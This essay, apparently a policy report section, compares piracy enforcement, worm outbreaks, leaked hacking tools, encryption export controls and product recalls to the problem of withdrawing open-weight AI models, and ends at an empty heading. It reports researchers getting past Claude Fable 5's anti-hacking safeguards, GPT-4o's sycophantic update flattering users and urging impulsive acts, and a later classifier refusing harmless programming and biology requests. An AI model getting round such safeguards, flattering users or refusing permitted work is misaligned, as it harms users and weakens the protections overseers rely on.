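In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individuals. When it announced the end of the campaign in December 2008, it had taken action against about 35,000 people. Most settled, typically for $3,000 to $5,000, because the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, one of the few who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

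The risk to any one person was small. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, 7,000 cases a year would mean about one case for every 2,900 people. At $4,000 per settlement, the average cost of sharing was $1.40 a year, far less than a subscription. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier research which found that the legal threats made people share less but left most of the music available. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide".

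Under a 2009 French law known as HADOPI, people caught sharing files illegally received two warnings and risked penalties, including the loss of their internet connection, the third time. A court ordered only one disconnection, for 15 days, before the government abolished that penalty in 2013. In earlier work, Danaher and colleagues found that the law raised digital music sales by about 25%, but they also cite a study of six countries with similar laws that found no increase in cinema revenue.

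A Swedish law of April 2009 let rights holders request the personal details of suspected file-sharers (TorrentFreak, *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic*, 2014). In *Piracy and music sales* (2014), Adermon and Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland before and after the change. They estimated that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% during its first six months. An earlier version of the paper, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on sales of DVDs or cinema tickets.

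Comparing the three countries removes the effect of anything that changed in all of them, such as the arrival of the streaming service Spotify in October 2008. The comparison can't fully separate the law's effect from that of the Pirate Bay convictions, which came 16 days later. In *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* (Beard, 2009), a record industry spokesman credited both. But traffic had already dropped the day after the law took effect, so the law probably had at least some effect.

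After six months the effects had almost disappeared. Danaher and colleagues attributed this to lax enforcement. Some Swedish internet providers had stopped keeping the records that identified their customers, and a test case over one provider's records lasted until 2012. Within a few months, people could see that little had come of the threat they had reacted to.

### Closing and blocking websites

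Megaupload was an online storage service where people uploaded files and shared links to them. It held 25 petabytes of files and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012, the US Justice Department shut it down and seized its servers. The criminal case moved much more slowly, and New Zealand's justice minister did not sign an extradition order for the founder, Kim Dotcom, until August 2024.

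*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compares film sales in 12 countries before and after Megaupload's closure. In December 2011, about 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2% in the United States. After the closure, sales rose most in the countries where Megaupload had been most popular, as would be expected if the closure turned pirates into customers. The closure raised the studios' digital revenue in these countries by an estimated 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. The same comparison a year later showed no such pattern, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

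By the lowest estimate, digital film sales were about 50% higher in Spain than they would have been without the closure, and about 5% higher in the United States. The overall figure is closer to the American one because most of the sales were American. But few of the displaced users became customers of these studios. The two sites had about 24 million visitors a month in the 12 countries, and the closure led to roughly 53,000 to 66,000 extra sales and rentals a week, or about one a month for every 100 visitors.

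In June 2011, police closed the German site kino.to, which only linked to films stored elsewhere. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Users of kino.to reduced their piracy by about 30% over the next four weeks, but their use of licensed sites rose by only 2.5%. Most soon switched to other pirate sites. An earlier version of the paper, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, also reports that new sites appeared quickly and left the market more fragmented, which might make it harder to disrupt again.

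Britain left file-sharing sites running but ordered internet providers to block them. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking, in which visits to the blocked sites fell by 80% or more. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. For the 2014 round, they had records from 24,620 internet users.

| Action | Were the files removed? | Effect on legal use | Period studied after the action |
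|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | Yes | Studios' digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% | 18 weeks |
| kino.to closed, 2011 | No | Its users' visits to licensed sites up 2.5% | 4 weeks |
| The Pirate Bay blocked in Britain, 2012 | No | No lasting increase | 3 months |
| 19 sites blocked in Britain, 2013 | No | Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites up 8% | 3 months |
| 53 sites blocked in Britain, 2014 | No | Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites up 7–12% | 3 months |

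When The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users went to similar sites or used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Blocking many sites at once makes switching sites harder, because people are less likely to know another one they trust. Suppose there are 60 equally popular pirate sites and each user knows three of them at random. If one site is blocked, every user still has at least two, but if 53 are blocked, about 68% of users have none and must search for a new site or try a legal one.

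Among the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites in the 2014 study, monthly visits to all tracked pirate sites fell from about 264 to about 78. Part of that drop would probably have happened without the blocks, since people who are unusually active in one period tend to be less active in the next. The legal alternatives had also improved. Netflix reached Britain only in January 2012, a few months before the Pirate Bay block, which may be one reason the later blocks did more to increase the use of legal services.

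The Megaupload and British studies both come from a Carnegie Mellon University research programme that receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, though the researchers say the association had no control over the work. Neither study shows whether the gains lasted. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge that people might gradually learn to trust other pirate sites, and that legal use would then fall back.

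### Cheap legal streaming

Recorded music revenue fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, so the early lawsuits did not restore the old business. Piracy declined later, as streaming spread. Surveys by IFPI, the record industry's international body, found that 38% of respondents got music illegally in 2018 and 29% in 2023, although the surveys covered different sets of countries. MUSO, a company that sells data on piracy, counted about 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, with about 14 billion for music and far more for television.

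Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, not enforcement, reduced piracy. Music services offer nearly everything for one monthly price, or free with advertisements, so a pirated copy saves the listener little money or trouble. Television programmes are split among many subscriptions. This difference is consistent with music being pirated less than television, but it doesn't prove that streaming caused the decline in piracy. Luis Aguiar and the economist Joel Waldfogel provided more direct evidence in 2015, when they estimated that Spotify's growth had reduced both music piracy and paid downloads. They calculated that the industry's total revenue had hardly changed.

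The two explanations are partly compatible. The British blocks raised legal viewing because there were legal services to turn to. In Sweden in 2009, music buyers already had download shops and Spotify, while film fans had little besides DVDs and the cinema, and the law affected only music sales. Enforcement seems to have worked best when a cheap legal service was easy to reach. For music, these services probably contributed more than enforcement to the long decline in file sharing, since the measured effects of enforcement were mostly small or short-lived.

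### What *Cox v. Sony* leaves of provider liability

In 2018 record companies sued Cox, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, for failing to cut off customers who pirated music. A company working for them had sent Cox 163,148 notices about infringing connections over roughly two years. Sony, one of the record companies, said Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, an appeals court ordered a retrial on the damages in 2024 but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

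The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six others joined Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion. He wrote that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends people to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can show this in two ways:

- The provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster had.
- The provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no other substantial or commercially significant use.

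A company is not liable just because it knows that some customers infringe copyright and fails to stop them. Ochoa (2026) says in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Court seems to have rejected an older test under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow and would have kept other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. A 1998 law shields providers from some claims if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that providers no longer need this protection, so they have little reason to keep such policies. A provider could now knowingly sell a connection to someone whose previous provider had cut him off for piracy.

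Copyright owners can still sue the infringers. They can also sue a company that profits directly from infringement and has the power to supervise it, a separate ground for liability that the Supreme Court did not review. The decision concerns what courts may infer from copyright law, so Congress could still give internet providers or file hosts an explicit duty to act. A government that wanted dangerous AI models taken offline could pass a similar law.

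### Many users or one determined holder

A law of that kind could quickly reduce ordinary use of an open-weight model. Most people can't run Kimi K3 themselves and depend on companies that host it. Willison counted seven of these on release day. They have addresses and bank accounts, and they have other customers to lose. Smaller models run on home computers, but many people still find them through a few large websites and simple apps. If those dropped a model, users would have to look for it elsewhere, and some would switch to a model that was easier to get.

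Removing a model's weights from the internet would be much harder than removing Megaupload's collection. Megaupload held as much data as 16,000 copies of Kimi K3, in a huge number of files from many users, so nobody could easily rebuild the collection. A model can reappear in full as soon as one person uploads it again, as LLaMA did despite Meta's takedown notices.

A ban that most holders obeyed would disprove the third premise of the argument against AI controls. None of the measures against file-sharing clearly achieved that. They did reduce piracy for a time, and a reduction is useful when the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a million people use a model to make fake sexual images of others, and each causes about the same harm. A law that leads 90% of them to stop prevents about 90% of the harm, even though 100,000 carry on.

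Now suppose that three of the million people holding a different model would use it to plan a deadly attack, and that any one of them could succeed alone. If the law had a 90% chance of stopping each of them, there would still be a 27% chance that at least one carried on. These three are also likely to be harder to deter than the other holders. If the law had only a 20% chance of stopping each of them, the chance that at least one carried on would be over 99%.

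The British blocks worked by making piracy inconvenient. Someone planning an attack will put up with far more inconvenience than someone looking for a film, and may have downloaded the model's weights before any ban began.

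## Attack software and encryption: what spread and what export controls did

Governments have tried to contain strong encryption and their own hacking tools, which they thought dangerous in the wrong hands. They kept their hacking tools secret but lost control of some. They have used export controls for encryption and, since 2013, for some commercial hacking tools. These controls require a person or company to get a licence before sending a product or its design abroad.

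### How a worm spreads

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as take over the computer. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. A worm combines an exploit with code that copies the worm to other computers, so it can spread without anyone opening a file. The simplest worms try internet addresses at random.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled this with an equation that also describes epidemics. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let *K* be the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start, when nearly all its targets are still clean. Later, a share *i* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only *K*(1−*i*) new ones per hour. The infected share therefore grows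 at this rate:

*di/dt = Ki(1−i)*

A computer worm spreads exponentially at first, with a doubling time of 0.693/*K*, where *K* is the rate at which each copy initially infects new machines. The spread levels off as uninfected vulnerable machines run out. *K* depends on how fast each copy searches and on how many addresses lead to a vulnerable machine, so repairing machines slows a worm. The Code Red worm of July 2001 switched itself off after a day and revived on 1 August, by which time *K* had fallen from 1.8 per hour to about 0.7. Because the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines in less than two weeks.

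Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much faster. It attacked computers running Microsoft's database software and infected at least 75,000. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds in the first minute, which makes *K* about 4.9 per minute. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and one infected at the start, the equation gives these figures:

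| Time after release | Infected machines |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 |
| 2.5 minutes | 54,900 |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 |

The real worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled the connections it used, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer destroyed no data, but it overloaded networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working. Microsoft had offered a software fix since July 2002.

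Slammer was 376 bytes long. Kimi K3 is about four billion times as large and runs on very few computers, so it could not spread this way. But a program written with a model's help could be as small as Slammer.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald based largely on unnamed former officials. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Some officials had discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept it secret until it learned that the exploit had been stolen.

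| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes a first set of NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft, warned by the NSA, releases a patch for the EternalBlue flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry worm spreads worldwide |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya worm spreads from Ukraine |

The Daily Herald points out that the Shadow Brokers released working exploits, which even a novice could use. Turning descriptions of the flaws into tools would have taken time and talent.

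WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in 150 countries (Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue*, 2018). According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, it disrupted at least a third of the hospital and other health service trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had told organisations in both March and April to install the patch. The worm stopped spreading within a day because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that it checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

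NotPetya did more damage. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a company's network, it used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to spread, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. In February 2018, the White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

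Nobody knows the exact cost. Wired lists losses of $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk, and cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total. The Irregular Warfare Initiative added up publicly reported losses and reached only about $4.9 billion, even though it counted $1 billion for FedEx. These totals may miss losses further along the supply chain. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the harm spread from the companies directly hit to their customers, multiplying the initial drop in profits fourfold.

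Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. This probably refers to infected computers rather than financial losses, since the largest reported losses were at multinational companies based elsewhere. Either way, Russia did not confine the attack to Ukraine, its target.

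Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). A stolen missile can be fired only once, but two hostile governments used the same exploit in separate attacks within eleven weeks of the leak, without either having to take it from the other.

### Second-hand tools for iPhones

Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, passed through at least three groups of users in 2025. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer use it against selected targets. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it against Ukrainians, and criminals in China later used it in broad campaigns. Jacobs reports in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data* that the kit exploited 23 vulnerabilities and that the security company iVerify estimated that tens of thousands of phones had been compromised.

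Google could not establish how the kit changed hands, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits. Tech Times' *Coruna iPhone Hacking Toolkit Links US Contractor to Global Cyberattacks* (2026) traces the kit to Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sold only to the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Peter Williams, a former manager at Trenchant, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling trade secrets to a Russian broker. Tech Times says he received $1.3 million for eight tools, including parts of Coruna. The evidence that Coruna came from Trenchant is weaker than the evidence that Williams sold trade secrets, because it consists mainly of former employees' statements and similarities in the code.

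A second kit, DarkSword, spread further. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used it since at least November 2025. Its code then appeared on GitHub, apparently by accident. *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026) reports that seven or eight independent groups were using it by August. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, November 2026) describes an operation that used online advertisements to deliver exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families to people in more than 47 countries. Roshan and Stein work for a company that sells protection against malicious advertising, so they have a commercial interest in the threat, but their account fits Google's.

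### What an attack needs besides code

Max Smeets, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that having attack code is very different from being able to carry out an attack. One reason is that a stolen exploit may stop working against its best targets within weeks, while a stolen bomb design would still work decades later. Using an exploit risks revealing the flaw it relies on, and once the software company learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch.

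The other reason is that an operation needs much more than an exploit. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) lists five requirements from his book *No Shortcuts*: people, which he considers the most important, exploits, other tools, infrastructure and organisation. According to Nakayama's (2023) review of the book, also titled *No shortcuts*, more than 40 states have publicly established a military cyber command, but only a few, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively conduct operations.

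WannaCry partly supports this view. The attackers had an excellent exploit but a poor system for collecting ransoms, and they received only about $140,000 in the first three months. Even so, the victims' files were encrypted. Organisation matters more to attackers who want money, intelligence or damage to a particular target than to those who don't care whom they hurt.

Exploits also go stale more slowly than the argument implies. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers found that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone publicly disclosed the flaw. Even after a patch comes out, people who haven't installed it remain vulnerable. EternalBlue leaked a month after its patch was released. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had fixed every flaw that the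 Coruna kit exploited by the time Google saw it in use, yet the kit still worked on phones more than a year out of date.

### Whether an AI model goes stale

A leaked exploit depends on one or a few flaws, but a general AI model can look for flaws in whatever software its user chooses, so patching one program doesn't make the model useless. The model may also supply some of the skill that Smeets thinks is hardest to acquire.

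| What an operation needs | From a leaked exploit | From a capable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| People | No skill beyond what the code contains | Some programming and analytical skill |
| Exploits | One or a few, until targets install patches | Possibly new ones for other targets |
| Other tools | Sometimes a complete kit | Much of the necessary code |
| Infrastructure | None | None, and the model itself needs hardware |
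| Organisation | None | Help with planning, but no reliable judgement of risks |

The evidence is stronger for the second row than for the first. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This reverses part of Smeets's argument, because a patch that protects updated machines also helps a model attack the others. For the first row, AISI's simulated company networks had no defenders, so they did not test whether a model could avoid detection or recover from being noticed, which is where experienced staff matter most.

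A model can still lose its value as a weapon if its targets improve. Developers of better hosted models can use them to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can find them. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, which gives defenders some time. How much that helps depends on how quickly system owners install the fixes.

### When encryption was a munition

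For most of the twentieth century encryption was mainly a tool of governments and armies, and the United States kept it on the same export list as weapons. In the 1990s American companies could easily get permission to export encryption only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try about 90 billion keys a second.

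| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the EFF's machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

The rules were already hard to enforce when Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The program gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for free. Somebody put it on the internet, and it was soon available abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

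Meanwhile, his supporters had found a legal way to export the program. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into software.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley in 1992, he had asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department had classified it as a munition. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The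 case ended in 2003 without a binding appeals court ruling.

The panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. That argument would be harder to make for model weights, which nobody can read that way.

### Why the United States relaxed the rules

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. Customers had little reason to want such systems, and the EFF's machine soon showed that 56 bits were too few. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review. People could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries remained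 banned.

The government had little to gain by keeping its export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The controls therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption, and a National Research Council committee had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The Bernstein case was another reason to relax the controls, since the government risked losing its power to license source code altogether.

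The controls were of some use to intelligence agencies. For most of the 1990s, browser makers obeyed the law and sold versions with weak encryption abroad, and most customers used whatever came with the product. A person who wanted to hide something could download PGP. Like the blocking of file-sharing sites, the rules affected ordinary users more than determined ones.

Export controls also left a lasting weakness, because many websites continued to support the old export-grade keys to communicate with old browsers. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and websites into using those keys. One version of the attack initially worked on 8.4% of the million most popular websites.

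A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so a foreign company didn't need an American copy. Training a leading AI model from scratch costs far more, which limits the comparison with encryption. Foreign companies could do without American model weights only where foreign developers had comparable models, as Moonshot now does in some respects, and only there would export controls on weights meet the same difficulty.

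### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses) and control their export through national laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covered software that evades a device's defences to extract or change data, or run an outsider's instructions.

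The controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, but not the software itself, since victims would then have needed a licence to take an infected phone abroad. They also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, which is much the same knowledge that security researchers use to find and repair flaws. Someone who discovered a flaw might have needed a licence to explain it to the foreign company that could fix it, and a multinational company might have needed one to discuss it with its own staff abroad.

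The dispute became serious when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015. The proposal received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of uncertainty about Japan's rules. The United States shelved its proposal and reopened talks with the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt knowledge exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, with an exemption for most ordinary security work.

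The effect of export licensing depended on the governments that granted the licences. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it in 2016, after hackers had published about 400 GB of the company's files, including evidence of sales to Sudan. Israel, which uses the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists but is not a member, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. The rules had more effect in Germany, where prosecutors in 2023 charged four former managers of FinFisher, a spyware company that had already become insolvent, with selling its product to Turkey without a licence.

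Like the rules on gun kits, these controls work on licensed companies but much less well on someone who leaks a tool or secretly sells it. American law already forbade Williams to sell Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker, and prosecutors could convict him but not recover the copies.

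## Recalling and repairing products, software and model weights

Prosecutors can't recover leaked files, but manufacturers do recall dangerous products, which means taking back, repairing or disabling ones that customers already have. The third premise of the argument against AI controls would be false if a developer or government could do the same with most copies of a published model. Recalls of physical goods are seldom complete either, but a partial recall of phones is much more useful than a partial recall of a file.

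### What a supplier can still do

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares a company's control over a hosted model with its lack of control over downloaded weights. The table extends the comparison to physical goods and software that customers install.

| | Physical goods | Installed software | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop sales** | Yes, but used goods still change hands | Yes, but pirated copies may remain | Yes | Only the developer's own downloads |
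| **Find holders** | Partly, from registration and sales records | Partly, from accounts and update requests | Mostly, from customer accounts | Rarely |
| **Repair remotely** | Only if the product is connected | Yes, if the owner accepts updates | Yes, for all users | No, but users may choose a newer version |
| **Disable** | Only if the product is connected | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| **Retrieve** | Partly, with refunds or free repairs | Rarely | Unnecessary, since customers have no copy | No |

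A company can sometimes delete a file from a customer's device. In July 2009, Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers and refunded the buyers, because the edition's supplier had no right to sell it in the United States. Amazon could do this because it controlled the Kindle's software, but it had no such control over copies on other machines.

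### Airbags and phones

The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators whose propellant deteriorates after years of heat and humidity. The inflator can then explode in a minor crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Carmakers had to recall about 67 million inflators in the United States. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020), a report by the recall's independent monitor, found that carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million. The completion rate was 79% for the vehicles that had generally been under recall longest.

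That was unusually high for old cars, as similar recalls typically stall at around 60% because carmakers struggle to find the remaining owners. Among older vehicles still awaiting repair, 20–30% of ownership records changed within a year. Even frequently updated registration data were wrong for about half of the unrepaired vehicles by that stage. So carmakers looked for owners through insurers, parts shops and utility bills. They also visited homes, offered cash and sent mechanics to customers.

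The recall was still going on in February 2026, when the carmaker FCA told the owners of about 225,000 vehicles not to drive them until a dealer had replaced the airbags, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026). FCA had already replaced more than 6.6 million inflators, according to the *Consumer Alert* from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. If each unrepaired vehicle has one or two faulty inflators, FCA still had about 3–6% of the inflators to replace. NHTSA had by then confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, compared with 18 in Buretta's report. For all makes together, KIRO 7's *‘Do not drive’: more than 225,000 cars added to Takata airbag warning* cites an estimate that about 5 million drivers have affected vehicles.

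Samsung got back a larger share of its Galaxy Note 7 phones, which it launched in August 2016 and recalled that autumn because the batteries could catch fire. The phones were new, and Samsung could send messages and software to them. By early November, about 85% had come back, and the company was releasing an update that limited charging to 60% of the battery's capacity (Weiss, 2016, *Samsung*).

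On 9 December, with more than 93% of the American phones returned, Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging or working as phones (MacRumors' *Samsung to Brick Unreturned Galaxy Note7 Devices With Software Update* (2016)). Verizon, a large mobile network, at first refused to distribute it because some customers had no other phone. By 23 January 2017, more than 96% of the 3 million phones sold worldwide had come back, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. Samsung credited the return rate to its ability to target each device and to restrictions by the networks. But most phones had come back before the December update, so refunds and the earlier warnings probably mattered more.

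Up to 120,000 phones were still missing, but a missing phone can't produce more phones, so the return of the other 96% removed roughly 96% of the danger. With a file, the remaining copies can be used to replace the deleted ones. If a government somehow deleted 96% of the copies of Kimi K3, and everyone with a copy sent it to one new person at a time over a 1 Gbit/s connection, the number of copies would return to its old level in about 16 hours.

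### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

A company that hosts a model can replace it without tracing users or recalling copies from them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

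OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured this behaviour, which it calls sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which may have rewarded the model for being agreeable.

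ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything to get the old version back, whereas the Takata recall was still unfinished after more than a decade. The reversal could not take back advice people had already received and perhaps followed.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order led to the withdrawal of two hosted models, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a public model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing security flaws.

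| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives the US government's directive |
| 12 June, evening | Anthropic shuts off both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

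The directive required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The log covers only one account, but it gives a good idea of how fast the shutdown was.

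The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed little hacking ability from the world. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

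White House adviser David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable 5 back into general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the restoration (Bove, 2026). Some users then complained that the model had become worse at programming and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

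Anthropic was technically able to obey at once, though lawyers can dispute whether using a hosted model from abroad counts as an export. Anthropic could also bring the model back with a new safeguard for everyone. Moonshot could do neither with downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

### The model that Microsoft tried to withdraw

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and deleted it within hours. Android Authority quotes the team's apology for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output. Several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again before the deletion, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had already put one version on its own servers and kept offering it after the withdrawal.

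Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page shows that a user called alpindale uploaded a copy on 16 April under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence allows redistribution and describes its permission as irrevocable, so Microsoft had a weaker legal position than Meta did after the LLaMA leak. In July 2026, more than two years after the deletion, Hugging Face counted 9,808 downloads of the copy over the previous month. Some of those may have been automated or repeated, but the model was clearly still in circulation.

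The team withdrew WizardLM-2 because they had missed a test, not because of a known harm, so the case doesn't show that the model was dangerous. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Microsoft and governments had pressed every large website to delete the copies. That might have removed most of the public downloads, at least until somebody uploaded the model again.

### What Article 93 can achieve

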